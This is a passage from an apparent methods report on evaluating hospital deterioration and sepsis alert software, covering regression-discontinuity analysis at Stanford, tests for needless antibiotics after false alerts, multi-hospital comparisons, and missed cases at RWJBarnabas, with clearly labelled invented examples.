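The researchers used a bandwidth of 7 points, which left 963 patients whose highest scores were between 58 and 72. An automatic procedure had chosen 6.09 points, but they thought an outlier below the threshold had distorted that choice. The table shows the estimated changes at the threshold, in percentage points.

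| Outcome | Bandwidth | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation of care (main result) | 7.00 | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation of care, automatic bandwidth | 6.09 | −11.9 | −22.3 to −1.5 |
| Escalation of care or death in hospital | 8.17 | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
| Transfer to intensive care | 6.04 | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | 8.24 | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
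| Death in hospital | 9.72 | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |

The main result amounts to about one fewer escalation for every 10 patients at the threshold, but the interval runs from one in 5 to one in 125. With bandwidths wider than 9 points, the interval included zero effect. The study found no sign of a change in deaths, but it was too small to rule out a moderate increase or decrease.

The researchers checked whether patients on the two sides of the threshold were alike and found no significant jump in age, other illnesses or the timing of the highest score. They also repeated the analysis for patients whose scores the software had calculated silently, either before the launch or on other units. Among them, escalations were 2.7 points more common just above the threshold (−3.7 to 9.1), so the fall in the main analysis was probably not an artifact of the score.

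The size of the effect is harder to believe. If about one in five patients at the threshold would otherwise have had an escalation, the huddles would have prevented half of those escalations. Small studies that find a significant effect tend to overestimate it. The score also gives staff little time to act. Patients reached its high-risk threshold a median of one hour before deterioration, compared with eight hours for the simpler NEWS, in the 362,926 patient encounters covered by *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*. So the true benefit is probably nearer the small end of the interval.

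Escalations could fall even if just as many patients got worse, because staff decide whether to call the rapid response team or move someone to intensive care. After a huddle, a team with a clear plan may manage the same deterioration on the ward. The planned checklist also covered code status (whether the patient wants resuscitation). If that discussion led some patients to decline intensive care, escalations would fall without anyone's condition improving. Adding deaths to the outcome weakened the result, as expected if this happened, but the difference could easily be due to chance or the wider bandwidth.

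### Testing the response at the threshold

Gallo and colleagues did not try to work out which part of the programme made the difference. The same design can help with this if the analyst plots examinations, orders or calls against the score instead of escalations. Here are two invented wards, with the share of patients whom a doctor examines within three hours of the score:

| Score | Ward A | Ward B |
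|---|---|---|
| 59 to 61 | 20% | 20% |
| 61 to 63 | 23% | 23% |
| 63 to 65 | 26% | 26% |
| 65 to 67 (alert) | 29% | 41% |
| 67 to 69 (alert) | 32% | 44% |
| 69 to 71 (alert) | 35% | 47% |

On ward A, doctors examine 32% of the patients with an alert and 23% of those without, assuming equal numbers in each row. A dashboard would show this as a 9-point response. But the rate rises steadily with the score and doesn't jump at 65, so the alert seems to have had no effect. On ward B, extending the two lines to 65 gives 27.5% from below and 39.5% from above, a jump of 12 points, whereas simply comparing patients with and without an alert would have given 21 points.

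Ward A shows no jump, which suggests that staff are ignoring the alert, unless their responses leave no record or they acted before it fired. The analyst can check whether they acted earlier by repeating the plot for patients with no earlier order. A test for fatigue would compare the jump for equally accurate alerts when staff receive many alerts and when they receive few.

If antibiotic orders jump by 12 points at the threshold while deaths and transfers stay level, doctors may be relying too much on the alert and treating patients because it fired. But detecting a change in outcomes takes far more data than detecting a change in orders. At Stanford, the interval for deaths was 12 points wide, so even a substantial benefit could have gone unnoticed. The extra patients treated may also have had infections that would have cleared slowly without antibiotics, in which case the benefit would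 appear in symptoms or length of stay.

### When the score changes every 15 minutes

The classic version of the design assumes one score per patient. With a score every 15 minutes, a patient who stays six days has 576 chances to cross the threshold. Treating each score as a separate patient would put many people on both sides of the threshold, so the analyst has to choose one score per patient. The highest score shows whether the patient ever reached the threshold, but an alert can change later scores.

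Suppose two patients would both peak at 72 if nobody intervened. The first reaches 65.1 in the morning, the alert leads to treatment, and her score rises no further. The second reaches 64.9, gets no alert, and climbs to 72 by evening. In the analysis, the first patient falls just above the threshold and the second falls well above it. The group just above the threshold therefore includes a patient who was heading for serious illness, while the group just below has no similar patient, so the alert looks less useful than it was.

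Gallo and colleagues recognised this problem and expected it, if anything, to make their result look weaker. But an alert can raise later scores, because worried staff measure vital signs more often and order more tests. That moves some patients out of the group just above the threshold, which can make the alert look better than it is.

Delaying an escalation could have a similar effect, because the researchers ignored scores after the first one. If staff in a huddle postpone a transfer from noon, when the score is 66, until evening, when it is 75, the escalation rate just above the threshold falls even though the transfer still happens.

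*Maximum Scores and Treatment Feedback in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Hait, 2026) shows how large such errors can be. If alerts only lower later scores, the error is the share of patients just above the threshold who are there because of an earlier alert, multiplied by how much their untreated risk exceeds that of patients just below. If the share is 20% and the difference in risk is 10 percentage points, the error is 2 points, so a true 4-point fall in bad outcomes looks like a 2-point fall.

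In that situation, the alert also leaves too many patients just above the threshold, and an analyst can check for this bunching. Gallo and colleagues found none, but a small study can miss it. If alerts raise some scores and lower others, the number of patients on each side of the threshold can match even though the result is wrong. In one of Hait's simulated examples, a true 4-point fall looked like a 1-point rise. Hait did not reassess the Stanford data, and nobody has shown that this happened there.

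Among patients within the bandwidth, the Stanford researchers also found little or no delay between a patient's first score of at least 65 and their highest score. They took this as a sign that alerts had not affected later scores much. However, an effective alert would produce the same pattern by stopping the score from rising. The group also excluded patients whose scores rose beyond 72.

A score from before any alert avoids the problem. Hait suggests using the patient's first score and, because patients who start below the threshold may cross it later, combining it with the ratio. The ratio then assumes that early and late alerts work equally well. At Stanford, few patients are likely to have started near 65, since only about 8% ever reached it. An analyst could instead use each patient's first score of 60 or more, since no alert can have fired before that score. Some of these scores will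 be just below 65 and others just above, but many will be nearer 60, so this method still needs a large hospital or several years of data.

### Visible scores and shared thresholds

Staff who can see a score of 64 may act on it without waiting for an alert. The jump then measures only the alert's effect beyond that of the visible score, so a small jump could mean that staff use the score well. The cardiac-arrest system in *Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* displays its risk scores to all staff. Holdsworth and colleagues planned to hide the scores at Stanford and show only which patients were at high risk, because they didn't trust the score to rank patients within that group.

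Staff can also influence a visible score more easily. A nurse who is worried about a patient at 64 might repeat the vital signs until the alert fires, while a busy colleague might wait before entering a high pulse. Patients just above and below the threshold would then differ in how worried their nurses were. Even when the score is hidden, staff may check patients at 64 less often because no alert fired. This would increase the jump at the threshold, just as it could increase the excess response in the randomised trials.

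Another hospital rule may take effect at the same value as the alert. At the Danish hospital in *Piloting a Nurse-Led Critical Care Outreach Service*, staff use one early-warning score to decide both how often to measure vital signs and whether to call a doctor or the emergency team. If an alert fired at a value where the hospital also requires more frequent checks, either the alert or the checks could cause a jump in treatment. A plot from before the alert went live would reveal an older rule, but not one that started on the same day as the alert.

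Under the Stanford protocol, a score that crossed the threshold was to trigger a flag in the patient list, a banner in the chart and a message to mobile devices. The jump at the threshold therefore measures their combined effect. Dividing it by the share of patients whose doctor received the mobile message would wrongly attribute any effect of the flag and banner to that message.

Simple point scores are often too coarse for this method. For example, the qSOFA score in the SCREEN trial runs only from zero to three, so a patient one point below the threshold has one fewer warning sign than a patient at the threshold.

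Hospitals also change their thresholds and models. In *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*, Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) propose recalculating each patient's score under the other models and thresholds used during the study, then comparing patients whose risks would have been similar throughout. In a simulated prevention programme that kept adjusting its threshold to refer 30% of patients, their method estimated that referral raised attendance by 24.0 percentage points, close to the true 24.7. To use this method, a hospital would have to keep its old models and their input data. A hospital that made only one or two changes could more simply analyse each period between changes separately.

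### Patients far from the threshold

Of the 771 Stanford patients in the study's baseline table whose scores reached 65, 421 peaked above 72 and were left out of the main analysis, so the estimated benefit may not apply to them. Gallo and colleagues point out that doctors may already recognise the sickest patients without an alert, while patients with low scores may be at too little risk for an alert to help. But the effect could be larger for some very sick patients, such as those who worsen suddenly between visits.

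The same limit applies to responses. A nurse who is slow to answer an alert at 66, where many patients turn out to be fine, may respond immediately when a score rises suddenly from 50 to 90. So the lack of a jump in responses at 65 can't show that staff would ignore an alert for a sudden rise to 90.

The estimate is more useful to a hospital considering moving its threshold by a point or two, because the patients near 65 are the ones who would gain or lose an alert. To learn about patients further from the threshold, Gallo and colleagues suggest changing it in steps and repeating the analysis at each one.

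## Antibiotics and tests given after false sepsis alerts

Extra antibiotics after displayed alerts point to commission errors only if the patients had no infection. An analyst can test for these errors among patients whose alert fired but who turned out to have no infection, by comparing how often staff started antibiotics, took blood cultures or gave fluids after displayed versus silent alerts. A hospital without silent alerts can run the scoring software on records from before the rollout to find when alerts would have fired, though other things will have changed since.

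A three-hour response window, starting when the alert fires, gives a doctor time to examine the patient and order treatment, and leaves out most unrelated prescriptions. Only new antibiotics should count, so the analyst first removes patients who already had an antibiotic order when the alert fired.

Reviewers then have to judge whether each patient had an infection, with or without sepsis, because someone with pneumonia and no organ failure also needs antibiotics. In the MetroHealth trial, the alert's positive predictive value for sepsis was 27%, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's evidence review *Patient Safety Practices Focused on Sepsis Prediction and Recognition*. Of the patients with silent alerts, which clinicians did not see, 70% received antibiotics within 28 days. At least 43% of these patients therefore received antibiotics without a visible alert and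 without having had sepsis when the alert fired. Many presumably had ordinary infections.

The reviewers should see scans, culture results and how the illness developed, but not whether the alert was displayed or how long treatment lasted.

Analysts can look for needless treatment with less work by counting the antibiotic courses that doctors stopped within two or three days, about when culture results come back. This count misses needless courses that doctors continued to be safe. It also includes patients who died or went home on tablets, unless the analyst handles them separately. The count has to be per alert, not per treated patient. If an alert raises the number of patients treated from 300 to 400, the share who stop early could stay at a third while the number of short courses rises from 100 to about 133.

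Harms such as *C. difficile* infection matter more than short antibiotic courses, but they are too rare for most hospitals to detect a difference in their rates between displayed and silent alerts. Hospital-wide rates can't settle the question either, because too much else affects them. *Incidence of Clostridium difficile Infection After Sepsis Protocol Antibiotics* reports that after a hospital introduced a sepsis order set (a prepared list of orders that a doctor can sign together), the share of emergency visits with antibiotics rose from 33% to 38%, while the rate of hospital-acquired *C. difficile* almost halved. The extra antibiotics are very unlikely to have caused that drop, so something else, perhaps better cleaning or a change in testing, probably outweighed any harm they did.

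### Counting the extra courses

In these invented figures, a hospital displays 1,000 alerts and silences another 1,000 at random, each for a different patient.

| | Displayed | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with an alert | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infected | 250 | 250 |
| Infected, with a new antibiotic within 3 hours | 180 (72%) | 155 (62%) |
| Not infected | 750 | 750 |
| Not infected, with a new antibiotic within 3 hours | 150 (20%) | 105 (14%) |

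Staff gave antibiotics to 150 uninfected patients after displayed alerts, but they would have treated about 105 of them anyway. The alert led staff to treat the other 45, which raised the share of uninfected patients given antibiotics by 6 percentage points.

That comparison has a weakness even in a randomised trial, because displaying the alert can change who appears to be uninfected. Imagine that 50 infections in the silent group never come to light because nobody took a culture. The reviewers will count those patients as uninfected and untreated, so the silent group's rate falls to 105 of 800, or 13.1%, and the excess grows to 6.9 points. Dividing by all patients with an alert avoids this:

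$$C=\frac{u_d}{n_d}-\frac{u_s}{n_s}$$

Here $u_d$ is the number of patients who started an antibiotic within the window after a displayed alert and whom reviewers later judged uninfected, and $n_d$ is the number of patients with a displayed alert. $u_s$ and $n_s$ are the corresponding counts for silent alerts. In the example, $C$ is 4.5 percentage points whether or not the 50 hidden infections are discovered. With this version, reviewers also only have to read the charts of the 590 patients who got antibiotics, not all 2,000.

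Comparing the displayed and silent groups doesn't protect against a bad infection label. If reviewers count anyone treated for four days or more as infected, and 40% of the needless courses last that long, they miss 60 needless courses in the displayed group and 42 in the silent group. The analyst then finds 27 extra courses in the displayed group instead of 45.

### Nine hospitals with the programme and six without

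If a hospital has never silenced its alerts, its results can still be compared with those of hospitals that never had alerts. Physician's Weekly summarises a study of 6,926 adults with severe sepsis or septic shock in 15 hospitals. In November 2018, nine of the hospitals introduced an Epic sepsis prediction tool, staff education and standard order sets, and the other six did not. The researchers compared the period from January 2016 until the launch with the seven and a half months after it. The Agency's review describes what appears to be the same study, by Schootman and colleagues, but says the hospital had developed the prediction model itself, so the result may not apply to Epic's own score.

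The researchers used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in the comparison hospitals from the change in the hospitals with the programme:

$$D=(Y_{1,\text{after}}-Y_{1,\text{before}})-(Y_{0,\text{after}}-Y_{0,\text{before}})$$

$Y_1$ is the average outcome in the nine hospitals and $Y_0$ the average in the six. The method allows the groups to start at different levels, but it assumes that without the programme their averages would have changed by the same amount. An analyst can partly check this by seeing whether the averages moved in parallel before the launch.

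The share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose by 11.7 percentage points in the nine hospitals with the programme and by 7.6 points in the six without it. A before-and-after study of the nine hospitals alone would have put the programme's effect at 11.7 points, although the other six had about two-thirds of that rise. The difference of 4.1 points could be due to chance (p = 0.084).

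Completion of the care bundle improved by 6.7 points more in the nine hospitals, according to Physician's Weekly, but that difference could also be due to chance (p = 0.105). The bundle was SEP-1, the set of steps that American hospitals report on to Medicare. It includes a lactate test, blood cultures and antibiotics within three hours, with fluids and further checks for patients with low blood pressure. Deaths, time in intensive care and length of stay did not differ significantly either.

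Physician's Weekly concludes that the programme did not improve outcomes, but that claim is too strong. The 95% confidence intervals, estimated from the p-values, run from roughly −1 to 9 points for prompt antibiotics and from −1 to 15 points for the bundle, so either could include a useful improvement in care.

Comparison hospitals matter even more for antibiotic use. *Association Between Implementation of the Severe Sepsis and Septic Shock Early Management* covered 117,510 patients with suspected sepsis in 114 American hospitals, from two years before SEP-1 began to two years after. Use of broad-spectrum antibiotics, which act against many kinds of bacteria, was already rising before SEP-1, and the trend did not change when SEP-1 began. An alert launched during those years could have seemed to cause an increase in prescribing that was already under way.

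Schootman's study also measured broad-spectrum antibiotic use, but neither summary in Physician's Weekly gives the result. Even a clear rise would be weak evidence of commission errors, because everyone in the study had severe sepsis or septic shock and commission errors affect patients who have neither. Testing for these errors would require scoring every patient in all 15 hospitals with the same software, including the six hospitals that had no alert. Antibiotic use could then be compared between hospitals with and without the alert, among patients whose score passed the threshold but who had no infection.

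### Separating the alert from the order sets and training

The nine hospitals introduced the alert, the order sets and the education together, so the study estimates only their combined effect. The 4.1-point difference in prompt antibiotics could come entirely from the alert or entirely from the education. The alert could also have slowed doctors down while the order sets sped them up by more.

There is evidence that the other two parts can improve care without an alert. *Employing quality improvement methodology in sepsis* describes a university hospital that introduced an electronic order set and a publicity campaign among staff. Staff completed the three-hour bundle for 6.6% of patients before these changes. Afterwards, they completed it for 24% of patients referred to the critical care team and 45.5% of patients for whom someone had opened the order set. The study had only 79 patients.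 The 45.5% figure also exaggerates the order set's effect, because a doctor who opens a sepsis order set already intends to treat sepsis.

The parts may also reinforce one another. *Effect of Performance Improvement Programs on Compliance with Sepsis Bundles and Mortality*, a meta-analysis, included 11 studies of the older 24-hour bundle. Compliance rose more in the four studies that combined education with changes to how staff worked than in those that did only one of these. If an alert works only when nurses know what to do with it, an analyst can't subtract a single value for its effect from the total.

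In a study by Schertz and colleagues, which the Agency's review describes, the difference in time to antibiotics depended on the comparison group. Patients treated under a sepsis alert and what the researchers called a navigator bundle got antibiotics 2.8 hours sooner than earlier patients whose hospital had no alert. The difference was 0.01 hours when the comparison was with patients treated at the same time under a simpler alert and no navigator. Either the simpler alert produced the whole gain, or treatment had become faster for other reasons.

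Researchers would need four groups of hospitals to separate the effects of the alert from those of the order set and training: one with the alert alone, one with the order set and training, one with all three, and one with none. A cheaper design gives every hospital the training and order sets, then silences alerts at random. This would also show whether the order set contributes to commission errors. If an antibiotic is already ticked in the order set, a doctor who wanted only a lactate test and cultures may order the drug too.

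### Blood cultures after alerts in Sydney

Li, Rathnayake and colleagues studied what followed each sepsis alert at a 570-bed teaching hospital in Sydney between December 2014 and June 2016 (*Blood Culture Ordering After Sepsis Alerts and Subsequent Patient Outcomes*). A rule-based alert fired 8,222 times for 4,092 adults who had not had a blood culture before the alert. The study had no silent alerts for comparison.

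Doctors ordered a culture after the first alert for 679 of these patients (16.6%). The median delay was 15.3 hours, and a quarter of the delays were longer than 70.8 hours.

| Hours since first alert | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a culture ordered so far | 2.3% | 3.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 5.7% |

Li and colleagues find these results concerning and suggest that alert fatigue may have contributed. But they excluded every patient who had a culture before the alert, which removed many of the patients doctors were already worried about and left mostly people in whom nobody suspected an infection. Only 477 of the 4,092 patients (11.7%) were diagnosed with sepsis. Of the 3,413 who had no culture, 92.5% were never diagnosed with it, so not ordering a culture was probably the right decision for most of them.

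The other 257 patients had a sepsis diagnosis but no culture, and 36 of them died. They are the cases to review for missed or late treatment. But the diagnoses came from hospital codes, and the study had no data on antibiotics, so some of these patients may have been treated promptly without a culture.

The relevant figure for commission errors is the 459 patients who had a culture but no sepsis diagnosis, about two-thirds of everyone with a culture. Counting all 459 as needless tests caused by the alert would be a mistake, because doctors often had good reason to investigate. Nearly a quarter of these patients went to intensive care, compared with 8.4% of patients who had neither a culture nor a sepsis diagnosis, and some will have had infections without sepsis.

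Culture orders clustered just after the alert, with 2.3% of patients having one ordered in the first hour and only 0.3% in the sixth. If 0.3% an hour was the background rate, about 4 of the 5.7 percentage points are above it. The alert could have caused these extra orders, but so could the fever or fast pulse that triggered the alert. At Stanford, where the hospital randomised its text pages, doctors ordered cultures within three hours for 5.1% of patients with a silent alert and 4.7% of those with a displayed one, according to the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. The three-hour figure in Sydney was 4.2%. The patients were different, and most of Stanford's were already on antibiotics, but the silent-alert figure shows that a rate like Sydney's can occur when nobody sees the alert.

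### Antibiotics in the SCREEN trial

SCREEN, whose results appeared in 2025, is the main recent trial that compared antibiotic use after visible and silent alerts. Based on figures from Critical Care Reviews, patients who had both an alert and a new antibiotic made up 11.8% of all patients on wards with visible alerts and 12.7% on wards with silent ones. Among only the patients with alerts, new antibiotics were 8.6 percentage points more common on wards with visible alerts. That difference could be mistaken for overtreatment if one ignores that more patients triggered an alert on the silent-alert wards.

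The trial also measured how many of the 90 days after admission each patient spent alive and off antibiotics. The averages were nearly equal, at 83.8 days with visible alerts and 83.9 without. But this measure is not sensitive enough to detect extra antibiotics prompted by alerts. If 8.6% of the patients who had alerts each received an extra five-day course, the average across the wards would fall by only about 0.06 days.

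Besides the increase in *C. difficile*, the adjusted odds of starting dialysis or similar kidney treatment were 20% higher with screening. According to Critical Care Reviews, heavier treatment and more antibiotics plausibly caused some of this harm. The pandemic and differences between the patients are also possible causes. The results are not separated by whether patients had an infection, so they can't be used to count commission errors.

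In Leisman and colleagues' trial of reminder pages, all cultures were negative for 69.0% of the paging group and 68.2% of the controls. The pages evidently didn't bring in many more doubtful cases, as one would expect, since clinicians had to suspect sepsis before a page could go out.

Without a comparison, such percentages are easy to misread as rates of false alarms. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports no positive culture in 84.5% of 659 children with an alert at admission, but also in 32 of the 35 children whom doctors suspected of having sepsis without an alert.

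### Judging clinicians by agreement with the model

Many evaluations measure how often clinicians agreed with the software and leave out treatment. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) argue that this often fails to show whether a system is useful. Their position paper groups four common measures under the acronym TRAP: trust, reliance, acceptance and performance on the AI's own task. All four assume that a person accepts or rejects an output and that the output answers the question the person is trying to answer.

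They give four reasons why this fails in hospitals:

- Clinicians often follow part of a recommendation, which a yes-or-no measure can't record.
- A tool may play a different role in practice than in the study. An alert that appears after the doctor has entered the order is superfluous, however persuasive it was in the laboratory.
- The software's task may be only a small part of the clinician's. Wrong advice may still lead someone to run a test or arrange a follow-up that helps the patient.
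- People find uses that the designers did not plan, such as showing the software's explanation to a colleague to justify a decision.

These objections also apply to the 25% of wrong alerts that providers confirmed at Johns Hopkins, a figure that records only agreement.

The commission-error test avoids most of the problem because it counts prescriptions. It includes a doctor who dismisses the alert but prescribes anyway, and excludes one who confirms it but prescribes nothing. Sivaraman and colleagues want researchers to measure how a tool affects clinicians' later tasks and goals, but don't propose abandoning reliance measures entirely.

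Their third objection still applies to the tests and fluids. A lactate test after a false sepsis alert may reveal internal bleeding, and a dehydrated patient may need the fluids. Reports should therefore list extra tests among uninfected patients separately from extra antibiotics, and should not assume the tests were errors. The first objection also applies to the antibiotics, because a doctor who gives one dose and stops the next morning has relied on the alert much less than one who prescribes a week's course. Counting days of treatment as well as patients treated records that difference.

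### When treating an uninfected patient is right

Even an antibiotic that turns out to be needless may have been a good decision. The doctor has to choose before the cultures are back, and the cost of waiting depends on how ill the patient is. Let $p$ be the probability of a bacterial infection, $B$ the harm that immediate treatment prevents in an infected patient, and $H$ the harm of treating an uninfected one. Treating at once is better when $pB$ exceeds $(1-p)H$, which means when $p$ is above

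$$p^*=\frac{H}{B+H}$$

Suppose a needless course of antibiotics does as much harm as 0.4 deaths per 100 patients. If immediate treatment saves 4 lives per 100 infected patients in shock, doctors should treat when the probability of infection is above 9%. If it saves only 0.4 per 100 infected patients who are not in shock, they should wait for more evidence unless the probability is above 50%. If the probability after an alert is 25%, doctors should therefore give antibiotics to a patient in shock but do more tests first on a patient who is not.

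The Agency's review offers some support for the contrast. It cites a large retrospective study in which each hour of delay in giving antibiotics was associated with more deaths among patients in septic shock. Among patients with sepsis but no shock, only delays of more than six hours were associated with more deaths.

In the invented hospital, displaying 1,000 alerts led to prompt antibiotics for 25 more infected patients and 45 more uninfected ones. Using the same values, if all these patients were in shock, the alerts would prevent about one death and do harm equal to about 0.2 deaths. If none were, the alerts would prevent 0.1 deaths and do the same harm. An analyst should therefore separate patients who were in shock when the alert fired from the rest, since the same number of extra courses can be worthwhile in one group and harmful in the other.

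The values of $B$ and $H$ are uncertain. In one study that the Agency cites, reviewers judged only 11 of 300 sepsis-related deaths definitely or moderately likely to have been preventable, and another 25 possibly so, which suggests that faster treatment can save fewer lives than hospitals hope. But a simulation that the Agency also cites estimated that giving antibiotics sooner would not significantly increase their side effects. Neither $B$ nor $H$ as defined here includes antibiotic resistance, which mostly harms other patients.

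Hospitals that try to treat sepsis earlier are likely to treat more people who turn out not to have it. In *A state-wide implementation of a whole of hospital sepsis pathway*, doctors ruled out sepsis in 8 of 876 patients (0.9%) before the programme and in 99 of 1,476 (6.7%) during it. Deaths fell from 11.4% to 5.8%. The extra patients without sepsis can't explain much of that fall. Even if none of the 99 died, leaving them out would raise the death rate during the programme only to 6.2%. Milder infections could explain more, since the share of patients with bacteria in their blood also fell, from 32.4% to 20.7%.

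## RWJBarnabas: what happens to patients the system does not flag

To find needless antibiotics, an analyst can start from the alerts and see what followed each one. Omission errors leave no row in the alert log, so to find them the analyst has to start from patients who got worse and check whether and when an alert fired.

At Stanford's threshold of 65, the Epic Deterioration Index missed about four in five of the emergencies it was meant to predict. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a meta-analysis in which the index had a mean AUROC of 0.79, so any threshold that keeps false alerts down will miss many cases.

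When an alert misses so many deteriorating patients, its absence should not reassure anyone. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 ward patients will deteriorate. If the alert catches one in five of them, and one in five alerts is correct (roughly Stanford's figures), it flags 50 patients, 10 of them correctly. Of the other 950, 40 will deteriorate. The risk for a patient without an alert is therefore 4.2%, compared with 5% for ward patients overall. A nurse who checks a patient much less often because no alert fired is relying on the system too much.

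### Looking back from the patients who deteriorated

The look-back starts with a list of deaths, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and reviewed sepsis cases. For each patient, the analyst finds out why staff had no alert in time.

| Why staff had no alert in time | Where to look |
|---|---|
| The score never reached the threshold | Score history |
| The score reached it only after the patient was plainly ill | Score history beside the vital signs |
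| The software had no usable score | Gaps in the score history |
| A rule suppressed the alert | High score with no alert in the log |
| The alert fired but the message failed | Messaging server |

These failures need different remedies. Lowering the threshold would not help a patient whose alert never arrived, as happened with all 22 alerts assigned to the app in Florida.

None of these reasons establishes an omission error, because staff might have been just as slow without the software. Suppose a man with abdominal pain has a score that stays at 42 all night. His nurse records normal vital signs at 22:00 and doesn't measure them again until 06:00, when his blood pressure is 84/50. A doctor orders antibiotics at 07:10. The record shows that no alert fired, that eight hours passed between checks, and that the order came 70 minutes after the first low reading, but not when his blood pressure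 fell or why nobody checked it sooner. The ward may have left stable patients alone overnight for years before it had any software, or his nurse may have spent the night with another patient whose alert had fired. Even a note reading "score low, continue routine checks" would show only that she had considered the score, since she might have made the same decision without it.

Reviewing many cases can at least show whether such lapses are becoming more or less common. *Reduction in omission events after implementing a Rapid Response System* reviewed the cases of patients who died on gastrointestinal surgery wards between 2010 and 2019, looking for "omission events" such as missed vital signs, late treatment and late transfer to intensive care. The share of patients with at least one such event fell from 40% to 20% and then to 11% over three periods, as the hospital introduced a rapid response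 system in 2012 and developed it further in 2016.

An omission event is broader than an omission error because it counts a lapse whatever the cause. The review also included only patients who died, so it left out those whom staff treated late but who survived. If rescue improved over the decade, some patients with lapses would have survived and been left out of the sample, and the fall from 40% to 11% would overstate how much the care itself improved.

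### Automatic calls at 11 hospitals

Nahass and colleagues (2026) evaluated the Epic Deterioration Index at 11 hospitals of RWJBarnabas Health in New Jersey, in a study published in *NEJM AI*. When a patient's score reached 60, the software sent a notification directly to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team. The health system piloted these notifications at its academic medical centre and quickly extended them to the other ten hospitals, according to Healthcare Innovation's *RWJBarnabas Health Sees Improvements Using Epic Deterioration Index*.

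The study covered 23,132 high-risk patients, whose scores had reached the alert range. The share of their stays with a rapid response activation rose from 25.3% before the rollout to 37.5% after it. In-hospital mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%, and the odds of death were 18% lower after adjustment for risk. Transfers to intensive care did not increase significantly.

Most high-risk patients still had no activation, so a notification evidently did not always lead to a visit. Suppression rules explain some of the gap. According to *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026), the system suppresses alerts for patients who are already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who had a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. A patient can therefore score above 60 and go unflagged. If staff ruled out sepsis after an alert at noon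 and the patient began to bleed internally at three, the team would get no message about the higher score.

An 18% reduction in the odds of death corresponds to a drop from 23.1% to about 19.8%, or 3.3 fewer deaths per 100 patients, for 12.2 extra activations per 100. If the extra activations accounted for the whole drop, they prevented one death for about every 3.7 activations. That rate seems implausibly high, although patients who would have had a visit anyway may also have had it sooner. The researchers credit a combination of staff education, greater awareness, alerts in the record and the automatic notifications. RWJBarnabas Health's announcement likewise credits the partnership around the algorithm.

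The ten later hospitals adopted the system in quick succession, so there was little time when some had it and others didn't. This makes it hard to separate the programme's effects from those of other changes in those years. Patients just below the threshold offer a partial check.

### Patients who scored 55 to 59

Among patients who scored 55 to 59, too low to trigger the automatic notification, 2.9% died before the rollout and 2.3% after it (adjusted odds ratio 0.99). Xi (2026) summarises the study for doctors in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*.

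There is no sign of harm in these figures. If staff had neglected patients just below the threshold, and some had died as a result, the odds ratio should have been above 1. The unadjusted odds fell by about 21%, but nearly all of that fall disappeared after adjustment, which suggests that it occurred because the later patients were at lower risk. In the flagged group, adjustment removed only about a quarter of the improvement. This difference supports the view that the programme helped, since a general improvement in the hospitals' care should have benefited both groups.

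But the ratio of 0.99 is a net figure. If staff training lowered the odds of death by 10% in the 55–59 group and neglect raised them by 10%, the ratio would also be 0.99 (0.9 × 1.1). Anyone who uses this group as a control for the flagged patients has to assume that the programme did not affect it, so they can't also use the ratio as proof of that.

Deaths near the threshold are also a weak test of false reassurance because a patient neglected at 57 who then gets much worse will usually pass 60 before dying, and so leave the 55-to-59 group. Flagged patients died about eight times as often as patients in that group, as one would expect if the researchers grouped patients by their highest score.

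This could hide harm. Suppose 1,000 patients' scores would all peak between 55 and 59 under the old routine, and 29 of the patients (2.9%) would die. After the rollout, nurses check them less often, and 40 of them worsen unnoticed until their scores pass 60. Of those 40, 12 die, including 7 who would have died anyway. The other 960 stay in the 55 to 59 group, and 22 of them die. The group's death rate falls to 2.3%, even though five more of the original 1,000 patients die. Nobody has shown that this happened in New Jersey, but the published rates can't rule it out.

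Deaths are also rare in this group. With 5,000 patients in each period, a study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the death rate from 2.9% to about 3.9%, a third more deaths. The death rate would not reflect a delay that added two days to a patient's stay without causing death.

These patients were also partly flagged. Pennic describes a yellow band for scores from 30 to 59, and an earlier account in Becker's Hospital Review mentions a "yellow alert" for scores of 31 to 59. A nurse who sees a yellow score of 57 has some reason to stay watchful. False reassurance is more likely with a green score of 20, particularly in a patient whose illness the index measures badly. Gallo and colleagues compared patients just above and just below Stanford's threshold, so their comparison can't cover these low-scoring patients either.

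### Time to treatment in the cases the system missed

A stronger test measures how long unflagged patients with a real emergency waited for treatment before and after the rollout, and compares that change with the change at hospitals without the system. Comparing unflagged patients with flagged ones would not work, because the illnesses a score misses are often hard for doctors to recognise too.

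The analyst runs the same version of the scoring software on the records of every hospital in both periods. The analyst then sets a starting point for each true case, such as the first dangerously low blood pressure, and counts the patient as unflagged if the score had not reached the threshold by then. Using the highest score of the whole stay would repeat the problem with the 55–59 group, since neglected patients would leave the unflagged group as they got worse and their scores reached the threshold.

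Here are invented median times from the first low blood pressure to the first treatment for it, in unflagged patients:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that introduced alerts | 3.0 hours | 3.4 hours | +0.4 |
| Hospitals without alerts | 3.1 hours | 2.7 hours | −0.4 |

The difference-in-differences estimate of the delay is 48 minutes, because treatment seems to have slowed by 24 minutes at the hospitals with alerts while it became 24 minutes faster elsewhere, perhaps because of a new guideline.

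The starting point depends on when nurses measure blood pressure. If a reassured nurse measures it every eight hours instead of every four, she may discover a fall in pressure four hours later, and the analysis will miss that delay because it starts timing only when she finds the fall. An analyst should also compare the gaps between vital-sign checks in patients with low scores. If those gaps lengthen after the rollout in hospitals with alerts but not in the others, staff are probably watching these patients less. The analyst can also study patients on continuous monitors, which record a fall in pressure whether or not anyone looks.

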